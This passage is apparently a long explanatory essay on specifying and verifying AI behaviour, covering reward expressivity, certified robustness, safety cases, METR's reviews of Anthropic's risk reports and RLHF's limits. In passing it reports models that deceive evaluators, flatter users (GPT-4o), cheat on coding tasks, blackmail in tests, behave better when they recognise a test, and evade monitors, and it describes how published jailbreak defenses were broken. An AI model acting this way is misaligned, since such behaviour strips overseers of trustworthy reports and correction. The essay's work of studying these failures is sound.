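The remedy is to include memory of past events in the agent's state. If the evening state records where the morning copy went, the reward can be one point for choosing the other site. The email rule also needs memory, because a reward that doesn't depend on past approvals can't distinguish a permitted email from a forbidden one. The bit that the mail gate stores for each file provides this memory. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that using several rewards at once also removes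 the limit for any set of acceptable fixed strategies. In the backup example, one reward could count copies sent north and another could count copies sent south, with at least one of each required.

Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists. The algorithm needs a complete description of a small environment and a list of the acceptable strategies, and nobody has these for an office agent. The theorem shows that a designer who picks a reward before deciding what the agent must remember may already have ruled out the intended behavior, but it doesn't show that good behavior is impossible to specify.

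### A goal that no amount of practice can guarantee

Temporal logic handles the backup task easily, since a formula can refer to earlier steps. Training an agent to satisfy a formula is a different problem. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) show that learning can be guaranteed only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run satisfies the formula. Otherwise, an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment cannot be nearly certain of learning a nearly optimal strategy after a limited number of tries. Formulas that use "never" or "eventually" usually fail this condition.

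In their example, an agent must press one of two buttons at every step. One button has a small probability p of moving the agent permanently to a safe room, and the other has the same probability of dropping it permanently into a pit. Otherwise nothing happens. The goal is to never fall into the pit, but the agent doesn't know which button is which.

If p is one in a million and the agent practices 10,000 times, it has about a 1% chance of ever seeing a button do anything. Otherwise it has to guess, and if it guesses wrong and keeps pressing that button, it will eventually fall. More practice would help for this value of p, but for any amount of practice there is a smaller p that makes it useless.

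If the goal were only to avoid the pit for the next 100 steps, the wrong button would cause a fall about once in 10,000 attempts. The agent could ignore a danger too rare to notice and still do nearly as well as possible. Ordinary rewards allow guarantees for a similar reason, because they usually give less weight to later events.

The theorem limits what an agent can learn by trial and error, not what a verifier can prove about a system whose workings are known. An engineer with the wiring diagram could tell which button is safe, and the mail gate can enforce a "never" rule because its designers know its code. Yang and colleagues list extra assumptions about the environment as one way around the problem. For example, if designers knew that p was at least one in 1,000, about 4,600 presses would reveal the right button with 99% probability. Designers can also settle for a time limit, or for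 a modified logic that gives less weight to the distant future.

Practice in a simulated office therefore can't by itself guarantee that the office agent will never leak a file. Someone also has to supply knowledge about the office and write it down correctly.

### What evidence would settle it

A company could test this by writing its email rules as formulas, proving that the office agent obeys them, and paying outsiders to find runs that satisfy every formula but that its managers still call violations. After each round, it would repair the rules and check that the agent could still do its job. If the outsiders found almost nothing after a few rounds, the company would have succeeded in writing down that kind of behavior. If they kept finding about as many violations in each round, the machine learning researchers' doubts would be justified. The company could then test broader requirements,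 such as giving honest advice, in the same way.

The existing evidence suggests that rules about events software can record will stop needing changes after a few repairs, as the repaired benchmark tasks and Vaid's cheating detector did. But nobody has written a first draft of a specification for an assistant's general conduct that a verifier could use, and Geng and colleagues' results show that even a handwritten digit is hard to specify.

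Writing down a partial rule may still help, even if no one intends to prove it. In a comment on *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, a researcher who works on testing tools says that putting safety properties into code clarifies what people mean and lets a computer search for counterexamples.

But most of the successful specifications needed repairs after someone saw them fail. Developers can accept this when a failure only lowers a benchmark score, but not when it leaks a confidential file, which can't be undone, or does worse harm. For such cases, verification researchers need to show that a narrow rule, correct from the first day, would be enough to prevent the harm.

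## What counts as a guarantee?

A company that has written its email rule correctly still needs evidence that the agent follows it. Besides proofs and ordinary tests, researchers use statistical certificates, which draw an exact conclusion from many random trials. Developers of the largest models also write *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

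The table orders these standards from strongest to weakest.

| Standard | Example | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof for all inputs | The mail gate never passes an unapproved confidential file | Every exception in the researchers' model of the gate | Wrong labels, other routes out of the company, faulty hardware |
| Statistical certificate | Small changes to a scanned page never change a classifier's verdict that it is confidential | Every exception within a set distance, apart from a small, known chance that the random trials were misleading | Larger changes, and a verdict that was wrong from the start |
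| Testing | The agent leaked nothing in 3,000 ordinary situations | With 95% confidence, a leak rate above about 0.1% in such situations | Rarer leaks, and situations unlike the tests |
| Safety case | The company argues that the agent is safe to use, citing all of the above | Nothing by itself | False premises, and dangers that nobody considered |

The claims are ordered by how little doubt remains about each. Ordering them by how much they cover would nearly reverse the list. The proof covers one route out of the company, while the safety case can address every danger the company worries about, including those that nobody can put into a formula. Much of the disagreement between the two communities is about whether near-certainty about a narrow claim is worth more than moderate confidence in a broad one.

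### A certificate from random noise

Randomized smoothing gives an image classifier a guarantee partway between a proof and a test. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out its exact form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). A program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. Then no change to the image smaller than

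R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the returned label. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The formula works because changing the image shifts all its noisy copies together. A change of size d shifts them by d/σ standard deviations, and in the worst case the leading label's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). For d = 0.64, the copies shift by 1.28 standard deviations, which in the worst case lowers the leading label's probability from 90% to 50% and raises the runner-up's from 10% to 50%. Any smaller change leaves the leading label ahead.

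Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If color values run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a distance of 0.64 could change one color value in one pixel by 0.64, or change all of the roughly 150,000 values in a standard test photograph by 0.0017 each, which is less than half a step on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

The certificate is statistical because nobody knows pA exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies and accepted a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. If 90,000 of the copies get the leading label, pA is at least about 0.897 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.63. A company that certified 10,000 images this way could expect up to about ten false certificates.

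The method needs only the classifier's answers, so it works on networks far too large for exact verifiers. On ImageNet, a large photo dataset, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was correct and certified at radius 0.5 for 49% of test images. But the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which is slower and usually less accurate than the original. The certificate also needs a sensible measure of distance. Two emails that differ by one word can mean opposite things, so a small radius around an email may include messages that should get a different response.

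### Three thousand clean tests

The testing bound is simpler to derive. An agent that leaks with probability p passes 3,000 independent tests with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. For p = 0.1% this is about 5%, which gives the 95% confidence in the table. In general, n tests without a leak give an upper limit on p of about 3/n at the same confidence.

A rate just under 0.1% still allows nearly a million leaks in a billion uses. To lower the limit to one in a billion, the company would need three billion tests without a leak. Aviation regulators generally expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can show this by flying, because it would take three billion hours, or over 340,000 years, without such a failure.

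The bound also assumes that the tests resemble later use. This is false if an attacker writes the messages or if the model recognizes a test and behaves better during it. METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work was about the model's awareness of tests.

Standards for ordinary software require test coverage, for instance that the tests together run every statement or take every branch of the program. Coverage means little for a typical neural network, which performs nearly the same operations on every input, so one test can run almost all of the code. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of car safety standards which found that about 40% of the software safety methods do not apply to machine learning.

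Testing is still the best way to find failures in alignment research. Tests uncovered blackmail by Claude 4 and cheating on programming tasks. A single bad transcript can refute a claim that a model never does something, and people can recognize blackmail without a formal specification.

### Defenses that passed their tests

The best evidence for demanding proof comes from research on *adversarial examples*, images that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from papers accepted at ICLR that year. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker who knew the whole network, and none came with a proof.

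Such an attacker normally computes the *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, and changes the image in the most damaging direction. Seven of the nine defenses worked mainly by making the gradient useless. One kind rounded pixel values, so a small change had either no effect or a sudden one. Another transformed the image at random before classifying it, so the attacker's calculation applied to a different image from the one being classified. The damaging images still existed, but the standard attacks could no longer find them.

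To compute the gradient, Athalye and colleagues replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation and averaged over many random transformations. Their attacks broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. The developers had tested their defenses against attacks that the defenses happened to disable.

The same thing has happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and planted instructions. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

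A sound certificate can't fail this way, because it covers every attack within its limits, including those that nobody has invented. But defenses without certificates can also work. One of the two defenses in the 2018 results that did not rely on useless gradients was adversarial training, in which developers train the network on attacked images. It had no certificate, and it kept much of its accuracy under the new attacks. The results also show that people other than the developers should attack a defense.

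### Proofs that held while the system failed

Proofs can also give false confidence. Many verifiers treat a network's rounded calculations as exact. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard used this flaw to find wrong answers inside regions that a verifier had certified as safe. They adjusted the brightness of an image until the verifier could barely prove that the image's label was stable, then searched near the edge of the proved region until rounding errors changed the network's answer.

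Such cases are rare in ordinary use because the image has to lie almost exactly on the boundary. But an attacker can look for the boundary, and the proof was meant to provide a guarantee against attackers. A verifier can allow for rounding in its calculations, as the tool PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran found a larger gap when they studied the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues had checked with Reluplex. The earlier proofs covered single pieces of advice, but avoiding a collision takes a series of decisions, and each turn changes the positions of the aircraft.

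Bak and Tran divided the possible positions, headings and previous advice into small cells and worked backward from collisions to see which starting points could lead to one. They generously assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight. When a collision seemed possible, they used smaller cells, until they found flights in which the original networks steered the aircraft into a collision.

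The earlier theorems were all true. Each network gave the required advice in the situations they covered, but meeting all those requirements did not ensure safe flight. Finding these collisions required a formal method, so the study is also a good argument for proving properties of whole systems. Guaranteed Safe AI calls for such system-level bounds, relative to a world model.

### The largest networks in the verification competition

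Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on this year's contest, held in Lisbon in July. The contest had 553 networks and 3,618 questions. As in 2025, the largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, which accounted for 18 of the questions.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose the size of their models, but DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, almost 5,000 times as many as VGGNet16. The number of inputs adds to the difficulty. One benchmark in the competition has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, while VGGNet16 has about 150,000 inputs and a language model's input can be longer than a book.

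The competition also shows how hard it is to say when a network has been verified. In earlier years, the organizers accepted a counterexample if it broke the requirement to within a small tolerance. One tool could prove a requirement while another submitted a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the stated conditions exactly. If its output broke the requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still got its points, but the organizers did not count it against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because rounding in their own reference calculation can still decide the closest cases.

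The benchmark SoundnessBench uses networks trained to contain hidden counterexamples, in order to catch false proofs that a comparison between tools would miss. SobolBox, which finished twelfth of 13, returns "holds" if a wide search finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", and by the standards in the table they count as testing. Claude wrote the runner-up, vibecheck, over two months under the direction of researchers at Stony Brook University.

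### How outsiders judge the largest models

For models hundreds or thousands of times larger than VGGNet16, companies rely on structured arguments instead. Barrett, Fox and colleagues divide these into three kinds in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). A company can argue that the model can't cause the harm (*inability*), that it could but safeguards would stop it (*control*), or that it could but wouldn't (*trustworthiness*).

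Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models up to July, uses all three in its section on misalignment. Three of the section's eight main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards are somewhat likely to limit the harm if it has gone unnoticed. Support for the second claim includes experience with earlier models, examination of how the company trained the current ones, and tests of their behavior. Anthropic's main doubts are that models might have more covert ability than it believes, that they might recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

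Anthropic rated the risk "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that the previous rating was "very low". It adds that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and retroactively worsened its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A safety argument had therefore depended for most of a year on a safeguard that was not fully working.

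Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low in July. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause one, and they put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

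Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the full version that were missing from the public one suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. They described their review as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

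METR (2026) had reached a similarly divided verdict in May on a different risk, that AI would automate research and development. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. The report relied partly on a small survey of the company's staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

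A company deciding whether to release a model may have to accept a conclusion that is probably true even though the argument for it is faulty, which a mathematician would not do with a theorem. If the conclusion depends on the models being unable to do something, it holds only until they improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, still rated the catastrophic risk as low but considered it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had saturated, so they could no longer show what the models were unable to do.

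Outsiders also have trouble checking the reviewers. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR much more access, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers of the assessment therefore have to trust METR's judgment, whereas anyone can rerun a proof checker. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that safety standards can't develop under such conditions, and adds that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

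An aircraft without certification can't fly, but it is also unclear what happens if an AI system's safety case fails. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a critic's complaint that Anthropic has dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

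### Adding up the doubts

A safety case has many parts, and a little doubt about each can leave a lot of doubt about the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues calculated this effect for part of an argument that a model can't give attackers dangerous help with hacking. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold, so 95% confidence in its conclusion required 99.3% confidence in every component.

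There are two ways to estimate confidence in an argument from confidence in its components. If an argument has seven independent components, each with 99.3% confidence, their probabilities multiply, and 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. The other method adds the doubts, and seven doubts of 0.7% come to about 5%. Adding them is more cautious, because the total is an upper limit on the doubt in the whole argument even if the components depend on one another. By that method, an argument with 100 components would need 99.95% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

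Few claims about a language model come close to that. If a conclusion depended on seven claims and someone were 90% confident in each, their confidence in the conclusion would be 48% if the claims were independent, and could be as low as 30% if they were not.

Barrett and colleagues note that different lines of defense can help. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned and monitors would miss 10% of the harm it attempted. If the two failures were independent, the chance of both would be 0.5%. But a model that hid its goals from the company's auditors might also be good at evading the monitors. If they missed half of what such a model tried, the chance of both would be 2.5%.

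Barrett and colleagues find it hard to justify the probabilities. They tried having language models play a panel of experts who estimate them and revise their estimates over several rounds. Other people can repeat this procedure exactly, which they can't do with a human panel. The estimates can still be wrong, especially if the models share a bias.

Barrett and colleagues also separate the risk stated in a claim from confidence in the argument for it. If a forecaster predicts sunshine, and such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20, the 95% describes the forecaster's method, not the weather. Aircraft and car makers have standards that specify how much checking each level of danger requires. Developers of frontier AI have no such standard and no comparable record, so they must decide for themselves how much checking is enough.

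Even so, writing the argument down has been useful. METR could say which of Anthropic's claims it accepted and which it did not, which would have been hard if Anthropic had only asserted that its models were safe. Proof has helped in a similar way on a smaller scale, because researchers who wanted a theorem had to state their assumptions about the software around a model. Statistical certificates have mostly been used on image classifiers and have contributed little to alignment so far.

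### What would settle the dispute

METR doubts whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This matters because the value of a "low risk" verdict depends almost entirely on how often a dangerous model would receive one. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous before reading its safety case. If the company's methods would rate 95% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones "low risk", that verdict lowers the reviewer's estimate only to 8.6%. If they would give that rating to just 5% of dangerous models, the estimate falls to 0.6%.

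Researchers can measure this by deliberately training faults into models and asking auditors to find them without being told what they are. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did so in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Three of four teams found the model's hidden objective, and the fourth had no access to the model's parameters or training data. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one model. By the testing bound, auditors would have to catch 299 planted faults in a row to show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 99% of them. Planted faults may also be easier to find than accidental ones.

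Companies could also make testable predictions. A company might state how often its agents will get around a restriction in the next six months, define what counts as a violation, and let an outside group count them. After enough such forecasts, readers would know how far to trust the method behind them. If the forecasts were also accurate for new and more capable models, verification researchers would have less reason to insist on proof for harms of that kind.

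No one can build such a record for catastrophes, which are too rare to count and too harmful to learn from by letting them happen, so it is hard to meet the demand for proof with more testing. Verification researchers would make their case much stronger if they repeated what Bak and Tran did for the aircraft networks on a system that contains a large model. That would mean proving or refuting a claim about what happens in the world and finding a serious failure that the developer's tests had missed.

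## Is human feedback the requirement or evidence about it?

Suppose a manager gives an office agent a thumbs-up for a reply to a client. A developer could train the agent to get more thumbs-ups. An engineer could use the thumbs-up to help work out a rule that the agent would have to follow whether or not anyone gave it a thumbs-up. Or the agent could treat the thumbs-up as evidence of what the manager wants. That evidence might be misleading, because the manager may not have noticed that the reply quoted last year's prices.

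Much deep learning practice makes human approval the target of training. Developers know that people sometimes approve of bad work, but the training program's only measure of quality is the reward model's score.

### A formula from five demonstrations

Formal methods researchers also learn from people, but they want to end up with a requirement that they can read, fix and check systems against. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) does this for a robot on a grid of colored tiles. The robot already has a rule to reach a yellow charging tile and never touch red lava. Its operator also wants it not to charge while wet, so after stepping in blue water it must cross a brown drying tile before charging. The operator demonstrates five acceptable routes instead of writing this second rule down.

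A program then searches 930 candidate formulas built from the four colors. It gives more weight to formulas that the demonstrations satisfy much more often than random movement would. If all five demonstrations satisfy a formula that random movement satisfies with probability q, the formula's weight is (1/q)⁵. That is about 1.7 for q = 0.9 and 100,000 for q = 0.1, because all five demonstrations would be unlikely to satisfy the second formula unless the operator was trying to. A formula that one clumsy demonstration violates loses weight but is not ruled out.

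After 95 seconds the program picked this formula, written here in the notation of the email rule:

G((yellow ∧ O blue) → (¬blue S brown)).

The missing rule is that whenever the robot is charging and has ever been in the water, it must have stayed out of the water since it last crossed a drying tile. This rule has the same structure as the repaired email formula, under which nobody may have edited a file since a manager approved it. A few demonstrations of careful emailing might therefore produce the email formula too, if "edited" and "approved" were among the terms available to the program.

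Someone has to supply those terms. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2021) searched much larger sets of candidates, but still used a small number of predefined terms. If no term covers updates from a linked spreadsheet, demonstrations can't teach the agent that these updates cancel an approval. The scoring also favors strict formulas, so it can turn a coincidence into a rule. If every approval in the demonstrations came from the finance director, a formula that names the finance director would score higher than one that accepts any manager. A person can spot this by reading the formula, which isn't possible with a reward model. ARIA's program is developing tools for such inspection.

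Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also learned an ordinary numerical reward for the simpler task of charging without touching lava. It worked until they removed one charging tile, after which the highest-scoring route went through the lava. Each step of delay cut a reward's value by 31%, so a charge four steps later counted for about 23% as much, and a short route through lava could outscore a long safe one. A formula that forbids lava rules out every route through it, however short.

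### A goal the machine never fully learns

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game, now often called an assistance game, between a human and a robot. Both players earn the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the human.

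In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human moves first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples.

| The human makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
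| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

A human working alone would do better to make two staples, but here that would suggest to the robot that the human cares little for paperclips. Making one of each is better because, although it gives up 0.02 now, it shows the robot that the two are worth about the same. With the best pair of strategies, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumed every action showed what the human likes best would misread this choice.

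The robot never learns θ exactly, but it narrows the range of possible values and acts on the average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should build machines that provably converge on the right purpose, rather than give them a fixed one. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve these games and no longer assumes a perfectly rational human. The problems it solves are still far simpler than those a robot would face in an office.

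Uncertainty about the goal gives an agent a reason to ask. Suppose sending a permitted email earns 1 point, sending a forbidden one loses 20, and asking the manager loses 0.1. An agent that is 90% sure it has permission would average 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 points by sending the email and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by asking first. It would keep asking until it was more than 99.5% sure. But if the designer had set the penalty for a forbidden email at 1 point instead of 20, the agent would stop asking at 90%. So an assistance game also needs a specification of the possible goals, their initial probabilities, and how people's behavior relates to what they want.

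### Before the machine has learned enough

Formal methods researchers can object that the machine has to act before it knows what people want. A quick way to learn about people is to experiment on them. A system in charge of a social media feed could learn a lot by showing people posts that frighten or enrage them. It could not use their values to rule this out, because it would not have learned them yet. Writing down interim values that forbid such experiments may be about as hard as writing down the final ones.

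Assistance games offer a partial answer. The robot receives the same reward as the human from the first move, so an experiment that hurts the human also lowers the robot's reward. However, the robot estimates that loss from its current beliefs. If the designer initially treated it as unlikely that people hate manipulation, the robot may manipulate them. It may also harm people for a short time in order to serve them better for a long time. The human in the paperclip game chose to give up 0.02 points, but here the robot would make that kind of choice for the human.

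Where possible, a fixed limit during the learning period is better. The mail gate, for example, blocks an unapproved file regardless of what the agent believes about the manager. But such a limit isn't always available, because no simple gate can detect which posts will enrage their readers.

Verification engineers have another reason to keep human preferences out of a system's main specification. A proof may have to cover every pair of concerns that can interact, so 20 concerns can mean 190 cases and 200 can mean 19,900. They would rather prove a simpler claim about the whole system and treat its model of people as an internal part. This works for compilers, because readers can rely on a proof about the final machine code without trusting a definition of the programming language. The simpler claim is much less clear for an assistant whose purpose is to help people.

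### When people approve of the wrong thing

Casper, Davies and colleagues list 23 problems with RLHF in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They consider 13 tractable, meaning better RLHF could deal with them, and 10 fundamental, meaning a full solution would no longer be RLHF. The table gives six of the problems.

| Problem | Verdict | Example or evidence |
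|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are hasty or careless | Tractable | Payment per example encourages them to cut corners |
| Evaluators can't see everything that matters | Tractable | A robot hand moved into their line of sight instead of toward the object, and they could not tell the difference |
| The task is too hard to judge | Fundamental | Evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in summaries |
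| A model can mislead evaluators | Fundamental | Models can earn approval by sounding confident when they are wrong |
| One reward can't represent people who disagree | Fundamental | In three studies, agreement rates ranged from 63% to 77% |
| A reward model can learn the wrong rule from correct labels | Fundamental | Many different rules fit the same labels |

Casper and colleagues call the distinction soft. They think better practice can reduce even the "fundamental" problems and other safety measures can compensate for the rest. They also say RLHF leads to less reward hacking than hand-written rewards do. Some of the problems would arise in formal methods too, because a formula can also be too hard for its readers to judge.

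*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model can mislead evaluators when nobody intends it to. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Another model wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to check each one and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could compare evaluators' approval with correctness before and after RLHF.

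| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

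Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing, since there were only two possible answers. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they weren't putting in less effort. Wrong programs typically failed the evaluator's first test before RLHF, but afterwards some passed every test the evaluator wrote, and their tangled code was harder to read.

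The flawed reward seems to be responsible. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time might have done better. The program reward was also a crude imitation of human checking, not a model trained on human judgments. Even so, approval stopped tracking correctness once the models were trained to win approval.

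Such training also makes approval weaker evidence. Suppose half of all answers are right, and evaluators accept 80% of the right ones. An accepted answer is then right 66% of the time if they accept 41% of wrong answers, but only 55% of the time if they accept 65.1%. An assistance-game agent would trust the evaluators' approval too much unless it knew they had become easier to fool.

A similar failure reached the public on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update's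 changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Some testers had found the model slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in trials rated it well, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary. OpenAI had therefore used approval both to train the model and to help decide whether to release it. Casper and colleagues had warned in 2023 that when the same signal is used for training and evaluation, both will fail in the same cases. OpenAI diagnosed its own model after the event, without a controlled comparison like the one Wen and colleagues made, but its explanation fits their findings well.

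### Rewards that the same feedback can't tell apart

Even perfectly honest and careful feedback can be consistent with more than one goal. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions would produce identical feedback, no matter how much of it people gave.

Suppose an agent watches a manager send price lists to clients, 10% of whom forward them to others. The manager may or may not mind the forwarding.

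| What the manager wants | Client keeps the list private | Client forwards it | Average if 10% forward it | Average if 50% forward it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minds forwarding | 2 | −8 | 1 | −3 |
| Doesn't care | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sending a list is worth 1 point on average in this office either way, so the manager would make the same decisions. An agent that guessed wrong would make them too, so it would do no harm here. In another office, where half the clients forward what they get, the same agent might keep sending lists when it should stop. Skalse and colleagues prove this more generally. If an action's possible outcomes have different odds in a new environment, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can give that action any average value there. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome, as they do in the table.

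Comparisons reveal more than demonstrations do in this case. A manager who compares a forwarded list with a private one shows whether forwarding matters. But comparisons can't determine the reward for events that never occur in the training environment.

People who make mistakes can reveal more about their preferences than people who don't. If someone always picks the better of two outcomes, their choices give only a ranking, which doesn't show whether they would prefer a guaranteed middling outcome to an even chance of a good or bad one. If they err more often when two outcomes are close in value, their error rate also shows how far apart the outcomes are. This works only if the mistakes follow the formula the learner assumes, and real people's mistakes won't follow it exactly.

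These results favor treating feedback as evidence about the requirement. A system that stores only the best-fitting reward loses the uncertainty about forwarding. An assistance-game agent that weighted each row of the table equally would calculate an average value of −1 for sending a list in the new office, so it would not send one. A formula learned from the same demonstrations would be just as ambiguous, but a reader could notice that it didn't mention forwarding and ask the manager.

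### Fixed requirements come from people too

Machine learning researchers can reply that people also make mistakes when they write fixed requirements. The first email formula was wrong, and so were two of the specifications that Fonseca and colleagues examined in systems with machine-checked proofs. A mistake in a fixed requirement stays there until someone complains, so correcting it also depends on human feedback.

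Feedback after release also helped end the GPT-4o episode. Users complained, and OpenAI restored the earlier version and changed its training. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. It would have been very hard to settle the right tone for all of them in advance.

Researchers can even treat a written requirement as feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes inverse reward design, in which a program infers what a designer may have meant from the reward they wrote and the setting they had in mind. If someone wrote the email formula for an office without linked spreadsheets, an agent using this method could treat the formula as less certain in an office that has them.

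The reply is persuasive when people notice the mistake and can undo it. Users noticed the flattery within days, but Wen's evaluators accepted many of the wrong answers, and nobody can take back a leaked price list. A formula also makes corrections easier to follow. Anyone can see what changed and run the proof again, whereas OpenAI's new reward signal weakened an old one without anyone changing a written rule.

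### Judging an assistant by its role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that anyone's preferences are the right goal. They point out that the people who compare answers for RLHF are usually judging whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, as a good assistant's answer should be, rather than saying what they would like for themselves. On this view, their choices are evidence about a standard for the assistant's role, which the people affected should agree on.

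People change their minds, and some choices have no answer to discover. This directly challenges making approval the target, as well as assistance games, which usually assume that the human has one unchanging reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between a democracy with a severe risk of poverty and a secure life without political freedom. That person may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. A good assistant would help with the decision without pretending to know which is better.

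The challenge to formal methods is milder, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend temporal logic for preferences about sequences of events. They would object to learning the formula from one person's behavior. If a manager often sends price lists to a friend at another company, five demonstrations might teach the agent that this is allowed, although it breaks the rules of the manager's job.

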